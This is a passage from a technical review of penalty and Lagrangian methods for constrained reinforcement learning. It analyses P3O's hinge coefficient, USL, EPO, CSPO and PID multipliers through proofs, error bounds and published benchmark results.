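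OmniSafe implements a cruder version that leaves the cost term unclipped and adds J_C − d without the factor 1 − γ, which makes the offset a hundred times larger when γ = 0.99. For a policy 10 units over the limit, the offset is 10 instead of 0.1, and a single update is very unlikely to lower the average cost advantage enough to cancel it. The hinge therefore stays on for the whole update if the last batch exceeded the limit by more than a small amount, and stays off if the batch was comfortably within it. Results from this code are evidence about switching the cost weight between 0 and κ, more than about the algorithm in the original paper.

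Zhang and colleagues also offer a schedule that replaces κ with min(ρκ, κ_max) after each gradient step, where ρ is greater than 1. Starting from κ = 1 with ρ = 1.1, for example, κ would reach a cap of 20 after 32 steps. They call this adaptive tuning, but the schedule depends only on the number of steps and never lowers κ, whereas an adaptive multiplier changes with the measured cost. Their parameter list gives a single κ of 20 and no values for ρ or κ_max, so the main results appear to use a constant κ.

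### Why a finite coefficient is enough

Let θ be the parameters of the policy network, and let L_R(θ) and L_C(θ) now be the loss and the constraint function before clipping, with L_C(θ) ≤ 0 when the policy meets the limit. Let θ̄ be the parameters of the best policy that meets the limit, and λ̄ the corresponding Lagrange multiplier. By Theorem 1, the penalized problem has the same solutions as the constrained one for any κ at or above the exactness threshold λ̄. With several constraints, κ must be at least the largest of their multipliers.

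The proof for one constraint is short. For any θ,

L_R(θ) + κ·max(0, L_C(θ))
≥ L_R(θ) + λ̄·max(0, L_C(θ))
≥ L_R(θ) + λ̄·L_C(θ)
≥ L_R(θ̄) + λ̄·L_C(θ̄)
= L_R(θ̄).

The first step uses κ ≥ λ̄, and the second uses max(0, x) ≥ x. The third assumes that θ̄ minimizes the Lagrangian, L_R + λ̄L_C. The last holds because either θ̄ is at the limit, so L_C(θ̄) = 0, or the limit does not bind, so λ̄ = 0. The penalty is zero at θ̄, so the penalized loss there is also L_R(θ̄), and no other policy has a lower one.

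This shows that θ̄ is a solution of the penalized problem. Ruling out a tie with an unsafe policy requires κ > λ̄, although Zhang and colleagues state the condition as κ ≥ λ̄ and *CSPO* repeats this. On the straight frontier R = 2C with a limit of 25, the multiplier is 2. At κ = 2, every cost from 25 to 100 gives the same penalized score of 50, so some solutions are unsafe. Any κ above 2 removes them. The error hardly matters in practice, because the multiplier is unknown and nobody could set κ exactly equal to it.

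The assumption in the third step matters more. Zhang and colleagues justify it by assuming that θ̄ is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point, meaning roughly that no small change to the policy can improve the return without exceeding the cost limit. Such a point also minimizes the Lagrangian if the problem is convex, but training a neural network is not a convex problem, so a very different policy may have a lower Lagrangian.

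Suppose a walking robot's best compliant gait has a cost of 25 and a return of 50, and near this gait each extra unit of cost adds 0.5 to the return. The local multiplier is 0.5, so κ = 1 looks sufficient. But the same network might also be able to represent a reckless gait with a cost of 500 and a return of 1,000. At κ = 1, the reckless gait scores 1,000 − 475 = 525, against 50 for the compliant one. The designer would need κ > 950/475 = 2 to reverse that ranking.

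More generally, κ has to exceed

(J_R(π) − J_R(π*)) / (J_C(π) − d)

for every policy π over the limit, where π* is the constrained solution. On a frontier that bends steadily, like the square-root curve, this reduces to the slope at the limit. On a frontier with a dent, like the one Spoor and colleagues measured for Hopper, it can be much larger than the slope at the limit. A finite coefficient may still be enough, but behavior near the limit does not reveal how large it has to be.

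The theorem also covers only one policy update. The exact update averages advantages over the states that the new policy would visit, which makes it equivalent to the original constrained problem. P3O has not run the new policy yet, so it averages over the states that the old policy visited. The same proof works for this approximate problem, but the threshold for κ then depends on the approximate problem's multiplier, which can change at every update as the policy and the batch change. A κ of 20 could therefore be above the threshold at one update and below it at the next.

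Sometimes the substitute problem has no solution. Zhang and colleagues end an update early once the policy has moved too far from the old one, and a policy far over the limit may not be able to comply within that distance. There is then no multiplier for κ to exceed, so the theorem does not apply. The hinge still lowers the cost, and they count it as an advantage of P3O that training can start from an unsafe policy without a separate recovery procedure.

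### The price of a large coefficient

Theorem 2 concerns the error from using the old policy's states. It depends on how far an update moves the policy, which Zhang and colleagues measure with the average Kullback–Leibler divergence δ, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They show that the substitution changes the penalized loss by at most

(1 + κm) · γε√(2δ) / (1 − γ),

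where m is the number of constraints. The quantity ε is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any single state, taken over both reward and cost.

In the experiments, γ is 0.99, κ is 20, and an update stops when δ passes 0.01. With one constraint, the bound is 21 × 0.99 × √0.02 / 0.01 × ε, or about 294ε. With two constraints, it is about 574ε.

These numbers are far too large to certify a cost limit. Even without the factor κ, the error in L_C can be as large as 14ε. If the new policy's choice of action adds an average of 0.001 to future cost in its worst state, the error can reach 0.014, or 1.4 units of total cost. In a task where one wrong turn leads into a hazard, ε could plausibly be ten or a hundred times larger, and the bound would then allow the true cost to differ from the predicted cost by 14 or 140 units.

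Real errors are probably much smaller than the bound, because it applies the worst state's error to every state. But the bound leaves out other errors in P3O, which come from clipping, noise in a finite batch, and mistakes in the estimated advantages.

The bound grows in proportion to 1 + κm, from about 28ε at κ = 1 to about 1,414ε at κ = 100. Smaller updates can compensate, but only slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of δ. Bringing the bound for κ = 20 down to the level for κ = 1 would require making δ about 110 times smaller, which would slow learning accordingly.

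Part of this growth is expected, because a larger κ makes the whole penalty term larger. The error in the predicted cost is the same at every κ, but a larger κ makes the update give up more reward because of that error. If the substitution makes a compliant policy appear to be one unit over the limit, an update with κ = 20 will give up to 20 units of return to remove an excess that doesn't exist, while an update with κ = 1 will give up at most one.

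Exactness requires a κ above the largest multiplier, which nobody knows before training, but a κ far above it can degrade performance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this tuning trade-off. Neither of the two theorems gives a usable number for either end of the range of suitable κ values, so experiments have to determine how wide that range is.

### Five tasks at κ = 20

Zhang and colleagues tested P3O on the following tasks, all with the same κ.

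| Task | Cost | Limit | Steps per episode | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntCircle | leaving a strip across the circle | 50 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| PointGather | collecting a bomb | 0.5 | 100 | 10 million |
| PointGoal (Safety Gym) | unsafe interactions | 25 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Navigation | touching hazards; hitting pillars | 25; 20 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Simple Spread | collisions between three agents | 0.5 | 25 | 5 million |

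AntCircle uses the same circle and strip as Achiam and colleagues' ant experiment, where a fixed weight of 1 was too low and 5 was too high. AntCircle's limit is looser, at 50 instead of 10. In PointGather, a simple robot collects apples and tries to avoid bombs, with eight of each in the arena.

The published averages for these two tasks come from five seeds, with 95% confidence intervals. The comparison includes CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, another constrained method that adjusts a multiplier during training.

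| Method | AntCircle: return; cost | PointGather: return; cost |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.92 ± 11.67; 46.18 ± 7.49 | 4.57 ± 0.54; 0.51 ± 0.10 |
| CPO | 214.45 ± 26.32; 57.66 ± 9.42 | 3.11 ± 0.29; 0.73 ± 0.17 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.82 ± 52.12; 27.71 ± 7.33 | 3.49 ± 0.33; 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| FOCOPS | 232.08 ± 19.87; 34.50 ± 11.21 | 3.14 ± 0.79; 0.51 ± 0.14 |

P3O has the highest return on both tasks. On AntCircle, its return is 34% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's and 9% higher than FOCOPS's. On PointGather, it is 31% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's and 46% higher than FOCOPS's. The paper's percentages are mostly lower, apparently because it divides each gap by P3O's return. The lead over FOCOPS on AntCircle is about the size of the combined uncertainty, so it could be chance, but the leads on PointGather are clearer.

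Zhang and colleagues say P3O satisfies the hard constraint, but the costs they report support only a weaker claim. On AntCircle, the average cost is within the limit of 50, but its confidence interval extends to about 54. If the interval reflects variation among the five seeds, the standard deviation is about 8.5, and roughly a third of such runs would end above the limit. On PointGather, even the average is slightly over. PPO-Lagrangian's runs on AntCircle would almost all comply, but they leave 45% of the permitted cost unused.

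The ideal hinge solution lies exactly at the limit, so an average of 0.51 against a limit of 0.5 could mean either that κ is slightly too low or that κ is high enough and the excess is noise.

PointGather also contains a test of a fixed weight, though nobody presented it as one. Each bomb the agent collects subtracts 1 from the reward and adds 1 to the cost. Ordinary PPO on this task therefore trains on the reward for apples minus the cost, which is a fixed weight of λ = 1. According to Zhang and colleagues, the deduction discourages the agent from collecting bombs to some extent, but PPO still exceeds the cost limit. P3O keeps the deduction and adds the hinge, so on this task it always penalizes cost to some degree.

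On PointGoal, Zhang and colleagues compare P3O with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian using only learning curves. They report that CPO exceeds the limit and call its high return "meaningless" for that reason. They extend the criticism to Safety Gym environments generally, but PointGoal is the only unmodified Safety Gym task in the paper.

### Changed limits and a second constraint

Zhang and colleagues also varied the cost limit on AntCircle. P3O learned a compliant policy at each limit, and its cost settled close to that limit. This agrees with the theory, but the experiment covers only one task, and a coefficient that works at a strict limit easily works at a looser one.

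The Navigation task, a modified Safety Gym task with separate costs for hazards and pillars, tests whether one coefficient can handle two constraints. When P3O trained an agent on only one of the constraints, the agent kept that cost within its limit but exceeded the limit on the other. An agent trained with both constraints in the loss met both limits by the end of training, but its return was lower than that of either single-constraint agent.

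Each hinge coefficient only has to exceed its own threshold, whereas the fixed weights in the grid search by Roy and colleagues have to be balanced against one another. A single large κ can therefore be used for every constraint, and the number of runs need not grow with the number of constraints. The Navigation results are consistent with this argument, but they are a weak test because the task has only two constraints. They also don't show that a fixed weight would have failed there.

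The learning curves from this task show another advantage of the hinge. Early in training, the agent often touched hazards but rarely hit pillars, because random movement seldom took it that far. As it learned to move faster, the pillar limit became the harder one to meet. The hinge for pillars could stay off until the agent exceeded that limit.

The hinge may also help an agent that has to learn to walk. An ant that can barely move stays near the middle of the strip, so its cost is below the limit and P3O trains it on reward alone. When the untrained agent starts above the limit, as it did with hazards, the penalty applies from the start, and with κ = 20 the first updates mostly reduce cost.

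### How wide is a wide range?

Zhang and colleagues write that the results are stable "in a wide range of κ". Their evidence is one set of learning curves for AntCircle with different values of κ. They don't quantify "wide" in the text, and the paper includes no such comparison for the other four tasks. κ = 20 worked reasonably well on all five, but testing one value on a task doesn't show where the stable range starts or ends. For example, 20 might be barely above the threshold on PointGather, or ten times higher than necessary.

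They attribute the success of a single κ mainly to advantage normalization. Before each update, the algorithm subtracts the mean from the batch's advantages and divides them by their standard deviation. Writing σ_R and σ_C for the standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages, the penalty in the original units is then

κ · σ_R / σ_C.

For example, if σ_R is 0.5 and σ_C is 0.1, κ = 20 corresponds to a raw coefficient of 100. Multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies σ_R by ten, which raises the raw coefficient to 1,000 while κ stays at 20. Normalization therefore removes the differences between tasks that come only from the units of reward and cost. This solves a large part of the tuning problem for a designer who would otherwise have to guess both scales.

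Normalizing by σ_R and σ_C doesn't remove the differences in how much return an agent can gain per unit of additional cost. σ_R and σ_C measure how much the effects of single actions vary, which is related to the slope of the frontier but distinct from it. They also change during training. When an agent learns to avoid most hazards, costs become rare, σ_C shrinks, and the same κ becomes a heavier raw penalty.

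Normalization can also interfere with the hinge. L_C adds the average cost advantage to an offset in the original units. If σ_C is 0.1 and only the advantages are divided by it, an update that lowers the predicted cost by 1 unit is treated as lowering it by 10. The penalty on a policy 10 units over the limit would then fall to zero after a tenth of the necessary reduction. Dividing the offset by σ_C too would fix this, but Zhang and colleagues don't mention doing so. The mismatch would slow the return to the limit over successive updates, though it would not change which policies count as over the limit at the start of each update.

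Normalization alone is unlikely to explain the result. Spoor and colleagues also normalized their gradients, yet their best fixed weights still ranged from 0.07 to 7.95. A hinge coefficient only has to exceed the right value, and 20 is more than twice the largest of these weights. The two normalizations differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but it seems that normalization narrows the spread of thresholds and the hinge makes it safe to choose a coefficient above all of them.

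High values of κ also have similar effects once the gradients are on a similar scale. While the hinge is active, cost accounts for about 91% of the combined weight at κ = 10, 95% at κ = 20 and 98% at κ = 40, so the direction of the update barely changes over this range. The step size may not change much either if training uses Adam, the optimizer that Zhang and colleagues cite, because Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. That would produce a plateau even where Theorem 1 does not apply. P3O would then come close to alternating between reducing cost and increasing reward, with little trade-off between the two.

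An experiment could separate these explanations by running the hinge and a fixed weight, each with and without normalization, over the same values of κ or λ on several tasks. The paper includes none of these comparisons. It shows that normalized P3O can use one coefficient on five tasks, but not how much of that comes from the hinge.

### Tuning the rivals

The comparison with adaptive methods depends on how well each method was tuned. Zhang and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian with a starting multiplier of 1 and a step size of 0.05, and FOCOPS with the same starting multiplier, a step size of 0.01 and a temperature of 1.5. They warn that both methods are sensitive to the starting multiplier and step size, and that poor choices can be "catastrophic". However, they report one configuration of each method for all tasks and describe no search for better ones. They also do not explain how they chose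 κ = 20 for P3O.

Using one configuration throughout fairly tests how a method performs without tuning for each task, and P3O does well on that test. This result is weaker evidence that P3O would beat a tuned PPO-Lagrangian. The implementations may also have differed. Zhang and colleagues built P3O and FOCOPS on the code of Ray and colleagues with the same rules and tricks, but they do not say whether they applied these, including normalizing cost advantages, to PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

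PPO-Lagrangian's result on AntCircle looks like a tuning problem. After about 333 updates, the average cost was still only 27.71, well below the limit of 50. The multiplier probably rose too far and then fell too slowly, so a different step size or a longer run might have recovered some of the lost return.

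## Later tests of fixed and scheduled hinge coefficients

To confirm that P3O has a plateau, another research group would have to train it at several values of κ on several tasks. Most later papers use P3O as a baseline for a newer method and run it at one value. Such a run can show whether that value keeps cost within the limit in a different code base, but not how much κ could change without affecting the result. The closest thing to a sweep comes from USL, a related method that applies a hinge penalty separately in each state.

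### P3O at its default coefficient

The results Ji and colleagues published with Safety-Gymnasium cover eight constrained single-agent algorithms, but not P3O. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* documents a separate benchmark on the same suite that includes P3O, with default settings for each algorithm and environment.

OmniSafe's *Case Study* compares P3O with PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and PCPO, a variant of CPO that first improves the reward and then moves the policy back within the cost limit. It covers four tasks, with five seeds and 10 million steps each, and plots the distribution of costs and returns over all episodes. It describes P3O as "relatively conservative", with lower costs but lower returns.

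One possible explanation for the agent's conservatism is that OmniSafe's hinge is cruder than an ideal one and tends to stay on or off for a whole update. An ideal hinge penalty would not make the agent conservative. Suppose an update with the hinge on lowers the cost by 6 and an update with it off raises the cost by 2. Under a limit of 25, the cost could cycle through 26, 20, 22 and 24. The average is 23, and only one batch in four exceeds the limit. A larger κ might make the cost drop further and the agent even more conservative, but the case study doesn't vary κ.

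*CSPO* ran P3O with κ = 20, the value from the original paper, on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, five seeds and 10 million steps. Its baselines come from OmniSafe, so it probably tested the cruder hinge too. On Hopper, the coefficient kept cost just under the limit, as intended, at 24.4 ± 1.7, and P3O returned 1,255 ± 246. That return was only 74% of the 1,692 that CSPO's own method earned at a cost of 7.1, so P3O's result would not count as workable under the 90% rule.

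Whether P3O earns a higher return than an adaptive multiplier on Hopper depends on whose multiplier results one uses. *CSPO* reports a return of 607 for PPO-Lagrangian, less than half of P3O's 1,255. Ji and colleagues report 1,348 for PPO-Lagrangian at the same limit, and Spoor and colleagues report 1,683 for a gradient-updated multiplier after 35 million steps. Both figures are higher than P3O's. Differences this large between versions of one baseline make a single P3O result hard to interpret.

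On the four navigation tasks, *CSPO* reports that its method outperformed all baselines, including P3O. The experiment ran P3O only at κ = 20, so the result isn't evidence that this value was a bad choice. The new method also had a small tuning advantage because its main parameter had different values for navigation and locomotion, while P3O used the same κ throughout.

*CSPO* argues that penalty methods need carefully tuned and often large coefficients, and that large ones can amplify errors in the estimated gradients. The P3O paper's error bound agrees with the second claim, but the paper describes κ as easy to tune. A test at κ = 20 alone can't settle that disagreement, because both positions imply that some coefficient would work.

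Both sets of results also reveal little about rare runs or episodes with very high costs. OmniSafe removed data points more than three standard deviations from the mean before plotting its distributions. *CSPO* reports interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the results. For example, five runs with costs of 20, 24, 24, 25 and 90 would have an interquartile mean of 24.3 but an ordinary mean of 36.6. Both methods are reasonable for describing typical performance, but a hard constraint must also hold in the cases they exclude.

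### A hinge in every state

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) contains the existing sweep of κ. The paper introduced Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), which was released in SafeRL-Kit, a toolkit with five safe learning algorithms and six tasks. Five of the paper's six authors had also worked on P3O, so the results extend the evidence for a plateau but don't replicate it independently.

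USL puts its limit on Q_c(s, a), the discounted cost that the agent can expect from now on if it takes action a in state s. It requires Q_c to stay at or below a threshold δ in every state the agent visits. With Q as the corresponding expectation for reward, training minimizes the average of

−Q(s, π(s)) + κ·max(0, Q_c(s, π(s)) − δ)

over states stored from earlier experience. Unlike in P3O, the hinge applies before the averaging. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the agent faces two states, one with Q_c = 0 and one with Q_c = 0.2. The average is 0.1, so a hinge on the average would charge nothing. USL's hinge charges for the excess of 0.1 in the second state, and the safe state can't offset it.

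Having a separate constraint in each state makes the exactness threshold harder to reach, because every state has its own Lagrange multiplier and κ has to be at least as large as the largest of them. In most states a small change of action may be enough to satisfy the constraint, but a car that is already sliding towards a wall may have no action that brings Q_c below δ, and then no finite multiplier is large enough. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the largest multiplier is intractable to estimate and may be infinite in critically dangerous states. They used κ = 5 for all six tasks.

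That value isn't comparable with P3O's 20 because P3O normalizes its advantages, while USL's published loss uses Q and Q_c in their original units. The same κ therefore had to work for tasks with very different rewards. Without a safety constraint, the return was 13.65 on a Safety Gym navigation task and 1,382 on SpeedLimit. In SpeedLimit, a four-legged ant earns reward for running forward and incurs cost for running too fast or leaving its lane.

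Because a trained network can still choose unsafe actions, USL adds a second stage while the agent is running. If the estimated Q_c of the chosen action exceeds δ, the algorithm shifts the action in the direction that lowers Q_c fastest, by at most 0.05 in each component, and checks again, repeating this up to 20 times. On SpeedLimit, five repetitions were enough for most steps. The check uses a learned estimate of Q_c, so an unsafe action can still pass.

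### A plateau at low cost

Zhang and colleagues varied κ on SpeedLimit and on MetaDrive, a driving simulator in which the cost counts collisions and leaving the road. They found that cost may fail to converge if κ is too small, but the learning curves are "robust and almost identical" once κ is large enough. This is the clearest plateau reported for a hinge coefficient.

However, the evidence covers only two tasks. The paper's main comparison uses five seeds, but Zhang and colleagues don't say how many they used for the κ curves. They also give no range for "sufficiently large". They recommend κ above 5, slightly more than the value they used themselves, and a grid search for better performance. The plateau appears to begin somewhere around or below 5, but they don't identify an upper end in the main text or the appendix.

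The driving task may also have depended less on the hinge than it seems. Zhang and colleagues note that MetaDrive's default reward already penalizes collisions and leaving the road, and that the task would otherwise be too hard to learn. If they kept that default, the agent trained under a fixed penalty even at κ = 0, and the hinge only had to supply the rest of the penalty. PointGather, one of the five tasks in the P3O paper, has the same complication.

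The curves are also hard to interpret because they come from the complete method, including the correction of actions. If this second stage corrects many of the unsafe actions that a weak penalty allows, different values of κ will look more alike. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each stage contributes by removing one at a time in an ablation on SpeedLimit.

| Stages used on SpeedLimit | Return | Unsafe steps |
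|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,382 | 95.34% |
| Correction only | 989 | 38.87% |
| Hinge only, κ = 5 | 1,016 | 5.05% |
| Hinge and correction | 966 | 0.63% |

The hinge accounts for most of the reduction in unsafe steps, and the correction alone can't replace it. This is consistent with the finding that a very small κ fails even with the second stage. But the correction could hide a difference of a few percentage points in unsafe steps between a moderate κ and a large one. A sweep of κ with the second stage switched off would show whether the hinge alone produces the plateau.

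Cost on the plateau is low but not zero. With the hinge alone, about 50 of every 1,000 steps were unsafe, twice Safety Gym's usual limit of 25. With the correction added, about 6 were unsafe.

The complete method's violation rate of 0.63% is probably still above USL's own threshold. In a long episode, an agent that violates the constraint in a fraction p of its steps has an average Q_c of about p/(1 − γ), or 100p with their discount factor of 0.99. A threshold of δ = 0.1 therefore corresponds to one unsafe step in 1,000, or 0.1%, which is about a sixth of the complete method's rate.

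A larger κ would probably not have helped much. If an episode on SpeedLimit lasts 1,000 steps, moving from the hinge-only policy to the complete method removes about 44 unsafe steps and lowers return by 50, or about 1.1 per unsafe step. At κ = 5, the reduction in penalty is more than four times the loss in return, so the training objective already strongly favored the safer behavior. Hinge-only training still didn't produce it, which suggests that the learned Q_c had errors or that the network couldn't represent the right action in every state. Both problems would remain at κ = 50, which may be why the curves stop changing.

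The similarity of whole learning curves also suggests a cause other than exactness, which gives different coefficients the same best policy but doesn't make training approach it in the same way. As with P3O, large values of κ may produce nearly the same updates. This would make κ easy to choose, but it wouldn't prove that the agent has found the constrained optimum.

The single value κ = 5 worked well on the remaining tasks. The table compares the complete method with TD3, the ordinary learning algorithm it builds on. The returns for the last two tasks appear to be success rates.

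| Task | TD3: return; unsafe steps | USL: return; unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilization | 238.5; 12.89% | 228.2; 0.00% |
| PathTracking | 248.8; 48.40% | 241.7; 0.17% |
| PandaPush | 0.16; 12.56% | 0.96; 0.17% |
| SafeDriving (MetaDrive) | 0.80; 3.81% | 0.73; 0.85% |

USL keeps at least 90% of TD3's return on all four tasks. In PandaPush, where a robot arm pushes a cube past an obstacle, USL succeeds far more often than the unconstrained TD3, perhaps because a collision also keeps the cube from reaching its destination. Only Stabilization, in which a cart balances a pole, reaches a rate that rounds to zero.

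Zhang and colleagues also varied the threshold δ on Stabilization. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 had little effect on the learning curves, but at δ = 1 the agent no longer reached zero cost. On the same task, they tried several fixed weights to show how hard it is to balance performance and safety that way. They didn't run the fixed weights on SpeedLimit or MetaDrive, so the paper doesn't sweep both λ and κ on any one task. It is plausible that the fixed weight is sensitive and the hinge is not, but this conclusion rests on comparing different tasks.

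### Coefficients that change during training

Raising the coefficient during training, as in the P3O paper's optional schedule, lets the agent learn the task before the penalty becomes large. Without a cap, the coefficient also eventually exceeds any finite exactness threshold.

EPO, a penalty method that *CSPO* describes and includes among its baselines, raises its coefficient in this way. For an excess cost x above the limit, its penalty is

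(1/μ)·[w·x + (1 − w)·x²],

and μ shrinks towards zero over a sequence of problems, so the coefficient 1/μ grows. A separate neural network adjusts the share w between 0 and 1. The squared part reacts strongly to large violations. The linear part keeps the sharp corner at the limit that allows an exact solution.

On the square-root frontier from the earlier example, the penalty is exact once w/μ reaches the threshold of 1. With w = 0.5, the cost settles at about 25.5 when μ = 1 and at exactly 25 when μ = 0.5. Reducing μ further doesn't change the ideal solution. A schedule can therefore reach the threshold without a search over separate runs, provided the linear part doesn't vanish. But the coefficient keeps growing past the threshold, so errors in the predicted cost reduce return more and more.

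*CSPO* reports the following returns and costs for EPO and for its own method, under a limit of 25.

| Task | EPO: return; cost | CSPO: return; cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,755; 13.9 | 3,232; 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 5,746; 13.1 | 6,497; 18.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,102; 10.9 | 2,008; 15.5 |
| Hopper | 1,340; 12.1 | 1,692; 7.1 |
| Swimmer | 42; 19.2 | 91; 4.8 |
| CarButton | 0.14; 24.2 | 0.70; 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 25.05; 25.2 | 27.11; 24.0 |
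| PointButton | 6.38; 24.3 | 10.15; 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 20.19; 24.6 | 23.79; 23.7 |

EPO meets the limit on eight of the nine tasks and exceeds it by 0.2 on CarGoal. On the five locomotion tasks, its final cost is only 44% to 77% of the limit, although in theory a growing penalty should bring the cost down to the limit from above and keep it there. Its return is also lower than CSPO's on every task except HalfCheetah, where both fall far short of the 2,871 that FOCOPS reached at a cost of 20.3. This could be because the coefficient grew so large that small, accidental violations triggered heavy corrections, but checking that would require the final value of 1/μ.

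On Hopper, EPO, which uses a scheduled coefficient, had a return of 1,340 ± 132, and P3O, which uses a constant one, had a return of 1,255 ± 246. These returns are too close to tell apart, but EPO's cost was about half of P3O's. The methods also differ in the squared term and the extra network, so this comparison doesn't isolate the schedule's effect.

A cleaner comparison of a constant with a changing coefficient comes from CSPO's own method, which combines an adaptive multiplier λ with a squared hinge. Let g be the predicted cost minus the limit, and let ‖∇g‖ be the length of its gradient, meaning how steeply the predicted cost changes with the policy's parameters. The total weight on cost is approximately

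λ + α·max(0, g)/‖∇g‖².

The second term comes from finding the smallest parameter change that would remove a fraction α of the excess cost. If the cost is 35 and the limit is 25, the target cost is 32 with α = 0.3 and 26.5 with α = 0.85. Dividing by the squared gradient length keeps the correction from overshooting when the cost function is steep. It also gives α the same meaning in every task, which is not true of λ or κ.

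The designers nevertheless chose α separately for each kind of task, using 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion, where they expected violations to be sudden and large. On PointGoal, larger values restored compliance faster but temporarily lowered the return. Similarly, in their theory, an update is sure to reduce cost only if the excess is above a level roughly proportional to 1/α, so halving α roughly doubles the violation that can persist before updates reliably correct it.

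A further experiment set α automatically to the relative size of the violation, (J_C − d)/d, capped at 1. With a limit of 25, a cost of 30 gives α = 0.2, and any cost of 50 or more gives α = 1. The experiment compared this rule with a fixed α on four navigation and four locomotion tasks, with five seeds for the navigation runs. Both versions complied with the cost limit about equally well. The automatic rule did not consistently earn a higher return than a well-tuned constant, but it may save a designer the work of choosing α.

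P3O may not share this tolerance for different schedules. In CSPO, the squared hinge shrinks to zero as cost approaches the limit, and the multiplier λ keeps the cost there. In theory, α therefore affects only how quickly the agent recovers from a violation, not the final policy. P3O has no multiplier, so a schedule that stopped below the exactness threshold would leave the agent permanently over the limit.

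## Whether adaptive multipliers remove the tuning

An adaptive multiplier keeps rising while the measured cost is above the limit, so it can't stop below the right weight as a capped hinge coefficient can. The designer no longer has to choose λ but must still choose its starting value and step size, and feedback control adds more settings. Fixed weights are fragile only relative to an alternative, so it matters how badly adaptive methods perform when those settings are wrong.

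A wrong fixed weight makes training settle at the wrong cost, and longer training doesn't help. An adaptive multiplier λ settles only where the cost equals the limit, or where λ has fallen to zero and the cost is below the limit. These conditions don't depend on the multiplier's starting value or step size, so in principle a poor choice of either should affect how training gets there but not where it ends. This holds in only some of the published runs.

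### Why the weight lags behind the cost

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the oscillations of Lagrangian training to the update rule, which adds K_I(J_C − d) to λ after each policy update. K_I is the control engineer's name for the step size η. Apart from the floor at zero, λ is K_I times the sum of all past excesses over the limit, which engineers call integral control. λ therefore keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit, even while the cost is falling. By then λ is large enough to push the cost well below the limit, and the cost has to stay there for a while to bring λ back down. In a run on DoggoButton1, where the four-legged robot presses buttons under a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

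A simple model shows how the step size, K_I, affects the cost. Suppose the cost falls by 10 units per update for every unit by which λ exceeds the right weight, and rises at the same rate when λ is too low. If the cost starts at the limit and λ starts 0.5 too low, a K_I of 0.001 makes the cost swing with a period of about 63 updates and peak 50 units above the limit. With a K_I of 0.1, the period is about 6 updates and the peak is 5 units above the limit. A larger step size makes the swings shorter and smaller, but in this model they never die out at any step size.

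Real training has some damping. With f as the negative of the return, g as the excess cost and θ as the policy's parameters, Stooke and colleagues write the motion as

θ″ + Aθ′ + K_I·g·∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This is the equation of a damped spring. The damping comes from the matrix A, which consists of the curvatures of return and cost. If both are linear in the parameters, A is zero and the oscillations persist, much as the multiplier's did on the straight frontier in the earlier example.

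### Proportional and derivative terms

PID control adds two terms to the accumulated one. With Δ as the current excess J_C − d, and I as the running sum of Δ (never below zero), the weight becomes

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, rise in cost)).

The proportional term K_P·Δ responds to the current violation, and the derivative term responds to its growth. The derivative term ignores falling costs, so it resists cost increases without slowing decreases.

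The table shows the rule applied to a made-up sequence of costs under a limit of 25, with K_I = 0.01, K_P = K_D = 0.02 and an initial accumulated weight of 1.0. In a real run the costs would react to the weight, but setting them in advance makes the timing easier to see.

| Cost | λ, integral only | λ, with proportional term | λ, with both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 35 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
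| 45 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 35 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With the integral term alone, the weight is still at its maximum when the cost has returned to 25. The proportional term makes the weight peak together with the cost, and the derivative term makes it respond sooner while the cost is rising.

In the spring equation, the proportional term adds K_P·∇g∇gᵀ to A. This addition doesn't depend on curvature and can only increase the damping. In the simple model, the swings disappear once K_P reaches 2√(K_I/10), which is 0.02 for K_I = 0.001 and 0.2 for K_I = 0.1. A K_P of 0.2 removes the swings for every K_I up to 0.1, which suggests why a proportional term would make the step size easier to choose.

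The integral term has to stay, though, because it supplies a positive weight when the cost is exactly at the limit. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) explain in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* that a proportional controller produces zero control when the error is zero. On the square-root frontier, a weight of λ = 2(C − 25) settles at a cost of about 25.5, the same as the squared penalty with κ = 1.

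### A thousandfold range of step sizes

Stooke and colleagues tested the idea on four Safety Gym tasks: PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2 with limits of 50, and DoggoButton1 with a limit of 200. They varied K_I over several orders of magnitude and combined it with a K_P of 0, 0.25 or 1, using four runs per setting. They measured safety during training by summing the cost above the limit over all iterations. Iterations below the limit count as zero, so they can't offset iterations above it.

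On DoggoGoal2, raising K_I without a proportional term made the oscillations in cost smaller and faster until they vanished, as in the simple model, but the largest values also reduced the return. With either nonzero K_P, most oscillations disappeared once K_I was above 0.0001, and return stayed relatively high while K_I was below 0.1, so the controller performed well on both measures over a thousandfold range of K_I. On all four tasks, the proportional term reduced total violations when K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

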